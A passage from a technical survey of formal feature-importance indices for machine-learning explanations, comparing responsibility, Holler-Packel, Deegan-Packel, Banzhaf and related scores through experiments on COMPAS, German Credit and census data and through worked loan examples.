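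These ties arise partly because the classifier bases each output on either race or the two synthetic features. When both would give the same output, fixing all three features guarantees that output, whichever the classifier uses. If none of the three belongs to a smaller explanation, they all have the same responsibility. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices rarely produce this tie because race usually belongs to more explanations than the synthetic features do.

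The counting indices ranked the synthetic features first in roughly 15% of cases. Biradar and colleagues report that race lost its high score when the classifier had mistaken a real record for an artificial one. Race did not determine the output in those cases, so ranking it first about 85% of the time is close to correct. Responsibility's 92% is too high because it includes cases in which race shared first place without determining the output.

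Biradar and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with only one synthetic feature. LIME never ranked race first but ranked it second in 98.4% of cases, and SHAP ranked it first in only 19.9%. The results for the three indices barely changed.

They then repeated the experiments with ten random seeds. For COMPAS, responsibility ranked race first in an average of 91% of cases in the LIME test and 93% in the SHAP test, with standard deviations of one percentage point. Each counting index averaged 83% and 84% in the same two tests. SHAP itself averaged 24%, with a standard deviation of six points, so its 41.6% in the main experiment was unusually good.

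The German Credit results were far less stable. This dataset describes 1,000 loan applicants. The classifier used gender for inputs it classified as real and the loan rate as a percentage of income for the rest. In the original LIME test, all three indices ranked gender first in every case. The table shows the averages and standard deviations over the ten repeats.

| Test and feature | Responsibility | Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel, each |
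|---|---|---|
| LIME test: gender first | 60% ± 33 | 53% ± 39 |
| LIME test: loan rate first | 44% ± 28 | 33% ± 35 |
| SHAP test: gender first | 25% ± 28 | 18% ± 23 |
| SHAP test: loan rate first | 23% ± 27 | 15% ± 22 |

In the SHAP test, the indices ranked gender first only slightly more often than the loan rate, and in most cases they ranked neither first. They still did better than LIME, which did not rank gender first in any repeat. But the main text's conclusion that the indices correctly identify gender in at least 87% of cases does not hold in the repeats.

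The COMPAS results are good evidence for calculating explanations from the model itself, because a method that does not sample inputs is unaffected by a classifier that treats sampled inputs differently. They are weaker evidence for any particular index, because all three indices used the same complete list of explanations. The approach also requires full access to the model, so an outside auditor who can only submit inputs and observe outputs could use LIME or SHAP but could not list the abductive explanations.

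### Six indices on census data

Biradar and colleagues (2021) made the broadest comparison among the indices, using contrastive explanations. They trained a decision tree of depth 5 on about 30,000 records from Adult-Income, a census dataset, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The tree was right about 84% of the time. They calculated six indices for each of 1,000 people.

The three additional indices were Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston. All three also give a feature credit for larger sets of features that can change the output, if that feature is critical to the set. The Johnston index divides the credit for each set equally among its critical features.

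The table gives the average cosine similarity between indices, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional.

| | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Shapley-Shubik | Banzhaf | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.927 | 0.992 | 0.959 | 0.983 | 0.949 |
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 0.940 | 0.802 | 0.868 | 0.785 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.940 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.983 | 0.944 |

Holler-Packel differs most from the other indices, probably because it is the only one that depends solely on how many explanations contain a feature. Two indices can have a high cosine similarity and still rank features differently. In the linear classifier with weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, the responsibility and Holler-Packel scores have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the feature with weight 20 ties for first on responsibility and comes last on Holler-Packel.

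Biradar and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked features were necessary or sufficient for the prediction. They called a set of features necessary if changing its values could change the prediction, and sufficient if fixing its values guaranteed the prediction. The table shows the share of people for whom the top features passed each test. The last row gives the best result possible with any choice of features.

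| Index | Top 1 necessary | Top 2 necessary | Top 3 necessary | Top 3 sufficient | Top 5 sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.804 | 0.984 |
| Holler-Packel | 0.305 | 0.792 | 1.000 | 0.403 | 0.877 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.879 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 1.000 |
| Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston, each | 0.980 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.860 | 1.000 |
| Best possible | 0.980 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.862 | 1.000 |

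The results for the single top feature follow largely from the definitions. For 98% of people, at least one feature could change the prediction on its own. Such a feature is a contrastive explanation by itself, so its contrastive responsibility is 1, which only other such features can match. The responsibility index was therefore certain to achieve the best possible result.

The Holler-Packel index was almost certain to do badly on the same test. Contrastive explanations are irreducible, so a feature that forms one by itself cannot belong to any other. Its Holler-Packel index is therefore 1, the lowest score a relevant feature can have, and any feature in two larger explanations ranks above it. Its Deegan-Packel index is also 1, but another feature must belong to at least three pairs, or to more explanations if they are larger, to rank above it.

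The outcome would be the opposite with abductive explanations. By duality, a feature that can change the prediction on its own belongs to every abductive explanation. No feature can have a higher Holler-Packel or Deegan-Packel index, and only another feature with the same ability can tie with it, so both counting indices would reach 0.980. Responsibility would rank the feature joint first with every other member of the smallest explanation. No set of one or two features was sufficient for any of the 1,000 people, so at least three features would share first place, and the choice among them would be arbitrary. The score of 0.305 is therefore not evidence against the Holler-Packel index over abductive explanations.

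Tie-breaking also affected the published results. When features had equal scores, Biradar and colleagues chose the one that came first in the dataset. Age and employment type come early and often form a contrastive explanation, which is why responsibility did slightly better than the Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston indices with two features. With three features this advantage disappeared, and responsibility fell behind the Deegan-Packel index on both tests. A different column order could have changed responsibility's results for two or more features, even with the same model and scores.

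The Deegan-Packel and Banzhaf indices sometimes ranked features differently. For a 35-year-old private-sector salesman, marital status belonged to three contrastive pairs, while age belonged to two pairs and a set of three. The Deegan-Packel index therefore ranked marital status higher, at 3/2 against 4/3 for age. The Banzhaf index ranked age higher because age was critical to 272 sets and marital status to 240. Biradar and colleagues regard the Deegan-Packel ranking as more intuitive here, but they do not recommend one index over the others.

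### Formal feature attribution against LIME and SHAP

Yu and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with formal feature attribution (FFA), the share of abductive explanations that contain a feature. They took the absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores and rescaled them to between 0 and 1. For each decision, they added up the absolute differences from FFA over all features and calculated Kendall's tau between each method's feature ranking and FFA's.

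| Data | Total difference, LIME | Total difference, SHAP | Kendall's tau, LIME | Kendall's tau, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tabular datasets, 6 to 15 features | 1.39 to 5.13 | 1.40 to 4.76 | −0.36 to 0.22 | −0.39 to 0.27 |
| 3 image tasks, 100 pixels | 11.50 to 17.32 | 8.28 to 17.90 | −0.33 to −0.02 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| 2 software-defect datasets, 13 and 16 features | 4.84 and 5.63 | 5.08 and 5.22 | 0.05 and −0.08 | 0.00 and −0.13 |

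These differences are large. On the census data, which had 12 features in this experiment, LIME's total difference of 4.48 averages 0.37 per feature on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME's and SHAP's rankings of tabular and software features were almost unrelated to FFA's. On the images, SHAP agreed moderately with FFA, but LIME did not.

For one COMPAS defendant who the model predicted would reoffend, FFA and LIME both gave the highest score to the fact that the defendant was not Asian, while SHAP gave it very little weight. In the income example with the explanations {Education, Hours} and {Education, Status}, LIME and SHAP both gave weight to the irrelevant feature Relationship and did not rank Education first.

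For full-size images of 784 pixels, Yu and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME with a two-hour approximation of FFA. Kendall's tau was between 0.24 and 0.42 for SHAP and between −0.80 and −0.66 for LIME, which would mean LIME ranked the pixels in nearly the reverse order. Ties may account for part of this surprising result, since many pixels can have an FFA of zero and the correlation can depend on how a program orders tied pixels.

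The differences that Yu and colleagues call "errors" are errors only if FFA is the right standard, as they state in the paper's conclusion. Someone who wants to know how each feature changes the average output could use the same figures to argue that FFA is a poor substitute for SHAP.

The experiments also partly compare the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices. Yu and colleagues found FFA and weighted FFA almost identical after rescaling. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s, for example, SHAP differed from FFA by a total of 10.07 and from weighted FFA by 9.81. The tabular decisions had between 1.4 and 33 explanations on average, depending on the dataset, and the small images had between about 4,000 and 16,000. The choice of index made little difference even when a decision had thousands of explanations, as one would expect if the explanations for each decision were similar in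 size.

### Newer results and the missing comparison

More recently, Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with nuSHAP, which is not one of the three indices but also bases its scores on sufficient sets. nuSHAP approximates the Shapley values of the 0-or-1 game defined by those sets. For a fair comparison, both tools used the same sampled inputs, so a set counted as sufficient if it guaranteed the output within the sample.

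Létoffé and colleagues measured how far the two tools agreed on the five most important features, using a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the top ranks most weight. Average agreement was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers and about 0.7 for a simple logical function, but 0 for handwritten digits. The paper describes the results as showing essentially no correlation, which is fair for the digits and several of the larger datasets but not for the small ones.

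In 2023, Biradar and colleagues left an empirical comparison of their three indices to future work. Yu and colleagues covered only the two counting indices, and Létoffé and colleagues covered none of the three. The missing experiment would calculate all three indices from the same complete lists of abductive explanations, for many real decisions, and report how often their top-ranked features differ. It would also need to report ties separately, because they distort the responsibility results in both the COMPAS and census experiments.

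None of these experiments asked people to use the scores. Yu and colleagues measured how closely FFA agreed numerically with other methods, but didn't test whether non-experts could understand it. A user study could show people the scores for a loan decision and ask which features were enough to guarantee that decision, or which changes would reverse it.

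## Criticisms: larger sufficient sets are ignored and impossible inputs are counted

The responsibility, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices depend entirely on the list of abductive explanations. Critics object that this list leaves out every sufficient set that contains an unnecessary feature, and that each explanation must guarantee the prediction even for inputs that could never occur.

### When the deciding feature ranks second

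Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has a steady job and at least one of savings, property or a pension. For an applicant who has all five, the explanations for the approval are {Guarantor}, {Job, Savings}, {Job, Property} and {Job, Pension}.

This example shows the Deegan-Packel index's bias towards features that appear in many explanations. Job scores 3/2 and Guarantor only 1, although a guarantor is enough for approval and a job is enough only in combination with another feature. The Holler-Packel index gives Job an even larger lead, 3 to 1. Only responsibility ranks Guarantor first, with 1 against 1/2.

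The two counting indices ignore information in larger sufficient sets. {Guarantor, Savings, Property} guarantees approval only because it includes the guarantor. But it earns Guarantor no credit, because savings and property are unnecessary and so the set is not an explanation. Guarantor is critical in nine sufficient sets, in which the other members are either Job alone or any of the eight combinations of savings, property and pension, including none of them. Job is critical in only seven sets, those that leave out the guarantor and include at least one of savings, property and pension.

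### Counting every set in which a feature is critical

Létoffé and colleagues adapted several older voting indices that give a feature credit for every sufficient set in which it is critical. In a model with n features, let S stand for any such set for feature i. The scores are:

- *Banzhaf: the number of sets S, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹.*
- *Shapley-Shubik: the sum of (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! over all S.*
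- *Johnston: the sum of 1/c(S) over all S, where c(S) is the number of critical features in S.*

The Shapley-Shubik score is the probability that i completes the guarantee when we fix the features one at a time in random order. It gives the most weight to very small and very large sets, whereas Banzhaf weights all sets equally. Naudot and colleagues illustrate this difference for eight players. With eight features, Shapley-Shubik gives a set of one a weight of 1/8 and a set of four a weight of 1/280, while Banzhaf gives both 1/128.

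In the guarantor example, n is 5. Guarantor is critical in one set of size one, four of size two, three of size three and one of size four. Its Shapley-Shubik score is therefore 1/5 + 4/20 + 3/30 + 1/20 = 11/20.

| Feature | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Shapley-Shubik | Banzhaf | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11/20 | 9/16 | 9 |
| Job | 1/2 | 3 | 3/2 | 3/10 | 7/16 | 11/2 |
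| Savings, Property and Pension, each | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/20 | 1/16 | 1/2 |

The Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston indices never rank a feature below one that it dominates. If i dominates j, we can match each set in which j is critical with a set of the same size in which i is critical. If the first set contains i, then i is critical in it too. Otherwise, we replace j with i. The replacement cannot make any other feature newly critical, so i's Johnston share is at least as large as j's.

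This also corrects the reversal in the linear classifier with weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 and a threshold of 51. The feature with weight 20 is critical in five sets and each feature with weight 15 in three, so their Banzhaf scores are 5/16 and 3/16. In the rejected loan application, however, the larger sets do not change the order. The Banzhaf scores are 5/8 for Age, 3/8 each for Credit and Bank, and 1/8 for Purpose, which gives the same ranking as the Deegan-Packel index.

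Létoffé and colleagues also suggest a "coverage" score that can be computed from the explanations alone. For yes-or-no features, it is the share of all inputs that match at least one explanation containing the feature. Guarantor covers 16 of the 32 inputs and Job covers 14, so Guarantor ranks first. But this ranking depends on how many values each feature can take. If the guarantor field had ten possible values instead of two, Guarantor would cover a tenth of the inputs and rank below Job again.

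### Which properties the indices have

Létoffé and colleagues compare the scores on nine properties. One of them, γ-efficiency, requires only that the scores add up to a total determined by the decision, so it does little to distinguish one index from another. The table compares six indices on the other eight properties.

| Property | Requirement | Indices that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set | Shapley-Shubik |
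| Symmetry | Features that always add the same value have equal scores | Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf, Johnston |
| Additivity | Adding two value functions adds the scores | All except responsibility and Johnston |
| Dummy player | A feature that never changes the value scores 0 | All six |
| Minimal monotonicity | A feature found in every explanation that contains another scores at least as high | All six |
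| Independence from class labels | Renaming the classes does not change the scores | All six |
| Consistency with relevance | Relevant features, and only those, have nonzero scores | All six |
| Consistency with duality | Contrastive explanations give the same scores as abductive ones, up to a constant factor | Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf |

Létoffé and colleagues require only that a score be independent of class labels and consistent with relevance. SHAP fails both requirements, but all six indices meet them, so they give no reason to prefer the indices that count larger sets. Létoffé and colleagues still find Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf the most interesting because of the other properties, which they don't consider mandatory.

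The differences in efficiency, symmetry and additivity matter less than they appear to in the table, because Létoffé and colleagues test these properties on general formulas that accept any value function, not just those derived from the explanations.

Unlike the three indices, the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf scores are the same whether they are computed from sufficient sets or from sets of features to change. If feature i is critical in a sufficient set S, then freeing everything outside S cannot change the output, but freeing i as well can. So i is also critical in the set of features to change that consists of i and everything outside S. This matches the sets on the two sides one to one, pairing a set of size s with one of size n − s + 1. Both scores stay the same because Shapley-Shubik gives these two sizes the same weight and Banzhaf ignores size.

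Létoffé and colleagues use the rule "x₁ and (x₂ or (x₃ and x₄))", with all four features true, to show that the minimal-set indices lack this property. The abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, and the contrastive explanations are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Each table cell gives the abductive score first and the contrastive score second.

| Index | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 3 and 4, each |
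|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2 |
| Holler-Packel | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 5/6, 1 | 1/2, 1 | 1/3, 1/2 |
| Banzhaf | 5/8, 5/8 | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/8 |

Duality is convenient when contrastive explanations are easier to list, the reason Létoffé and colleagues give for studying it. But a score with this property cannot separate a feature's role in guaranteeing the output from its role in changing it, so anyone interested in only one role need not see the lack of duality as a fault.

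### Estimating the Shapley-Shubik score

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes how nuSHAP, the tool from the comparison with SHAP, estimates the Shapley-Shubik score. The program draws a random order of the features, fixes them one by one, and gives a point to the feature that makes the set of fixed features sufficient. In the order Savings, Property, Job, Guarantor, Pension, for example, the point goes to Job. A feature's score is its average number of points over many orders.

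An irrelevant feature never makes a set sufficient, so its estimate is always exactly 0. A relevant feature can also get 0 if it rarely makes a set sufficient and does so in none of the sampled orders. The published experiments used enough orders to keep a feature's error below 0.0015 with a probability of at least 98.5%.

Checking sufficiency for every set in every order would be too slow for a complex model. nuSHAP therefore checks only a sample of inputs, which may be the training data. This check is fast and doesn't need access to the model's internals, but its guarantee holds only for that sample. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues describe exact computation of these scores as an open research topic.

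### Giving credit for insufficient sets

A 0-or-1 value function treats all insufficient sets alike, although some come much closer than others to guaranteeing the output. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) measures this closeness by counting adversarial examples. It defines an adversarial example as an input that differs from the instance on exactly the features of one contrastive explanation and receives a different output. Fixing any feature of that contrastive explanation rules out all of its adversarial examples.

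Let N be the number of contrastive explanations, and let w(C) be the number of adversarial examples that belong to contrastive explanation C. The value of a set is the number of adversarial examples it rules out, divided by N. Applying the Shapley and Banzhaf formulas to these values gives two scores, which Huang and colleagues call AxFi:

- *Shapley version: (1/N) × the sum of w(C)/|C| over all C that contain i.*
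- *Banzhaf version: (1/N) × the sum of w(C)/2^(|C|−1) over all C that contain i.*

In one example, a classifier has three features, and every pair of them is both an abductive and a contrastive explanation, so the responsibility, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices give all three features the same score. But {1, 2} has one adversarial example, {1, 3} has four and {2, 3} has two. The Shapley and Banzhaf versions both give features 1, 2 and 3 scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1. They agree because all the sets are pairs. Feature 3 ranks first because fixing it rules out six of the seven adversarial examples.

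The weights can also rank features strangely. Huang and colleagues give a case with two contrastive explanations, {1}, which has one adversarial example, and {2, 3}, which has five. The Shapley version scores feature 1 at 1/2 and feature 2 at 5/4, even though feature 1 can change the output by itself and belongs to every abductive explanation. Raw counts favour features with many possible values, because these create more inputs to count. Huang and colleagues' program reduces this effect by using the proportion of adversarial examples instead of their number.

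If every weight is 1, the Shapley version is the Deegan-Packel index over contrastive explanations, divided by the number of those explanations. The original problem can therefore recur with contrastive explanations in place of abductive ones. Suppose the bank requires a guarantor and either a job or all three of savings, property and a pension. For an applicant who has everything, the contrastive explanations are {Guarantor}, {Job, Savings}, {Job, Property} and {Job, Pension}. With yes-or-no features, each has exactly one adversarial example. Both AxFi scores are 1/4 for Guarantor and 3/8 for Job, although losing the guarantor alone would end the approval and losing the job alone would not.

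The AxFi scores can differ considerably from weighted FFA. Huang and colleagues compared the top five features on ten datasets, using a measure that gives the most weight to the highest ranks. Average agreement between the Shapley version and weighted FFA ranged from 0.08 for a wine dataset to 0.79 for one of two software-defect datasets. Because the comparison changes both the weights and the type of explanation, from abductive to contrastive, it can't show which change matters more.

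AxFi takes polynomial time to compute for decision trees. On a tree for the Adult census data, it took 0.006 seconds on average, compared with 0.020 for weighted FFA. For boosted trees and logistic regression, counting adversarial examples is generally intractable, so the program estimated the weights from 5,000 samples for each contrastive explanation. With sampling, AxFi was slower than weighted FFA, taking 493 seconds compared with 433 on the slowest dataset.

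### The case for minimal sets

One reason to use only minimal sets is that adding features to them gives the reader no new information. Someone who knows that a guarantor is enough for approval already knows that a guarantor with savings is enough. The Banzhaf score nevertheless counts both sets in Guarantor's favour.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because adding unnecessary features to a sufficient set never gives those features credit. Adding an irrelevant feature such as shoe size to the model also leaves Guarantor's Banzhaf score unchanged, because it doubles both the number of sets in which Guarantor is critical and the formula's divisor, 2ⁿ⁻¹.

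A stronger advantage of minimal-set scores is that a reader can trace them to particular explanations. Job's Deegan-Packel index of 3/2 comes from three pairs, each worth 1/2, which the reader can check individually. Its Banzhaf score of 7/16 also depends on four larger sets that nobody would offer as reasons. Scores over larger sets also depend on explanations that do not contain the feature. If the bank stopped counting a job in an applicant's favour, Guarantor's Banzhaf score would rise from 9/16 to 1, although the explanation {Guarantor} would not have changed. Its Deegan-Packel index would stay at 1.

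Processing larger sets can also take more computation, since a decision may have exponentially many of them even when it has few explanations. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge this as a disadvantage of the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf scores.

The guarantor example is therefore a good argument against counting explanations without giving enough weight to small ones, but not against using minimal sets in general. Responsibility ranks the guarantor first using only the explanations, and so does an index whose weights fall steeply enough with explanation size to reproduce responsibility's ranking.

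### Inputs that cannot occur

An abductive explanation must guarantee the output for every combination of feature values, even impossible ones such as a pregnant man or a teenager with forty years of work experience. It may therefore include a feature only to rule out cases that never occur.

Suppose that nobody with 50,000 or less in the bank has a credit score above 700. The rejected loan applicant's balance of 50,000 then rules out a score above 700, so {Purpose, Bank} is enough to guarantee rejection and Credit is no longer necessary in {Purpose, Credit, Bank}. The explanations become {Age, Credit}, {Age, Bank} and {Purpose, Bank}. Each table cell gives the responsibility, Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel scores in that order.

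| Feature | All combinations count | Only possible combinations count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1/2, 2, 1 | 1/2, 2, 1 |
| Credit | 1/2, 2, 5/6 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |
| Bank | 1/2, 2, 5/6 | 1/2, 2, 1 |
| Purpose | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1/2, 1, 1/2 |

The model and the applicant are the same in both columns, but the scores differ. From the first column to the second, Purpose's responsibility score rises, Credit's Holler-Packel score halves, and Bank goes from scoring below Age on the Deegan-Packel index to tying with it.

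Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary abductive explanation contains at least one explanation that is valid under the constraints. Excluding impossible inputs can therefore remove unnecessary features from explanations, but it can also create new explanations that have little to do with the model. For example, a model might output 1 for anyone who is not pregnant. For a man, the ordinary definition gives one explanation, that he is not pregnant. Once we exclude pregnant men, his gender becomes a second explanation, because it guarantees that he is not pregnant. Gender's score rises from 0 to 1 on all three indices, although the model never uses it.

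Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous and show that there can be exponentially many. In the ten-feature version of their example, the model outputs the value of feature 10. In possible inputs, feature 10 equals 1 exactly when at least five of the other nine features equal 1. For an instance in which every feature equals 1, the ordinary definition gives only {10}. Excluding impossible inputs adds 126 explanations, because any five of the other nine features then also guarantee the output.

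| Feature | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, the only one the model uses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the other nine | 1/5 | 70 | 14 |

Spurious extra explanations affect Holler-Packel the most, because it counts each one in full. Deegan-Packel reduces their effect only by a factor of five here. Responsibility still ranks feature 10 first, but a single spurious explanation with one member gives that member the top score, as happened with gender.

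Inflated sizes affect responsibility most, because the score depends only on the smallest explanation containing the feature. Suppose a feature belongs to one pair and ten explanations of size five, and an impossible input forces an extra member into the pair. The feature's responsibility falls by a third, from 1/2 to 1/3. Its Deegan-Packel index falls by about 7%, from 2.5 to 2.33, and its Holler-Packel index stays at 11. If the extra member had been added to one of the larger explanations instead, responsibility would not have changed.

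### Removing redundant explanations

Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to discard an explanation if another sufficient set covers all the same possible inputs and more. A set covers the inputs that match it. In the ten-feature example, {10} covers every possible input that any of the other 126 explanations covers, so it is the only one left. Feature 10 then scores 1 on all three indices, and the other features score 0.

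Two explanations can also cover exactly the same possible inputs. In another of their examples, feature 3 equals 1 exactly when features 1 and 2 both do, so {1, 2} and {3} are equivalent. Cooper and Amgoud's "preferred" explanations include only one from each equivalent group. This shortens the list for a reader but makes the scores arbitrary. Keeping {3} gives feature 3 a score of 1 on every index and the other two 0, while keeping {1, 2} gives feature 3 a score of 0. Calculations of the indices should therefore include both.

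The remedy also makes the calculations harder. Checking whether a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete, but checking whether a sufficient set passes the coverage test is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Both checks take polynomial time when restricted to a sample of inputs.

Restricting the check to real records also excludes impossible inputs, but a sample can lack inputs that are possible. Cooper and Amgoud give a model that outputs 1 when features 1 and 2 are both true or features 3 and 4 are both true. Their sample contains no case in which feature 1 is true and feature 2 is false. Feature 1 alone then counts as an explanation, which raises its responsibility from 1/2 to 1 and lowers feature 2's to 0.

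Explanations derived from a sample can contradict each other. A sample might support "it milks its young" as the reason a mouse is classified as a mammal and "it lays eggs" as the reason an eagle is not. A platypus does both, so the two explanations would guarantee opposite outputs for it.

### Accepting a small failure rate

Relaxing the guarantee can also reduce the influence of rare or strange inputs. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) studies sets of features that preserve the output for at least a chosen share T of the matching inputs. Setting T = 1 gives ordinary sufficiency, and a lower T usually allows smaller sets. For one family of simplified neural networks, the paper's explanations were one third to two thirds shorter than ordinary abductive explanations.

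In their worked example, a decision tree has three features and the only abductive explanation is {1, 2, 3}. Feature 3 alone preserves the output for 70% of matching inputs. Features 1 and 2 together preserve it for 75%, but neither reaches 70% alone. With T = 0.7, the explanations are therefore {3} and {1, 2}.

| Feature | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, each | 1/3, then 1/2 | 1, then 1 | 1/3, then 1/2 |
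| 3 | 1/3, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 1/3, then 1 |

Responsibility and Deegan-Packel now rank feature 3 first, while Holler-Packel still ties all three features. A small change in the threshold can also undo this result. For example, with T = 0.71, feature 3 would no longer be an explanation by itself.

Probabilistic explanations also may not stay sufficient when features are added, as ordinary sufficient sets do, and much of the theory depends on this property. Adding a feature can lower the share of inputs with the same output. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a job except those who have debts and no savings. For an approved applicant with a job, debts and savings, fixing only the job preserves approval in 3/4 of cases. Fixing the debts too reduces the share to 1/2. With T = 0.7, {Job} meets the threshold but {Job, Debts} does not, so the features no longer form a simple game.

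Removing features one at a time until no single feature can be removed can therefore miss a much smaller set that still passes. Izza and colleagues accept this risk to make the calculation practical. They cite earlier results for decision trees in which 99.8% of the sets found this way contained no smaller set that passed.

Lowering the threshold does not exclude impossible inputs, because Izza and colleagues' definition gives every combination of values equal weight. If a set never fails on possible inputs, but a tenth of the combinations matching it are impossible and the model gives all of those a different output, the set reaches only 90% and misses a threshold of 95%.
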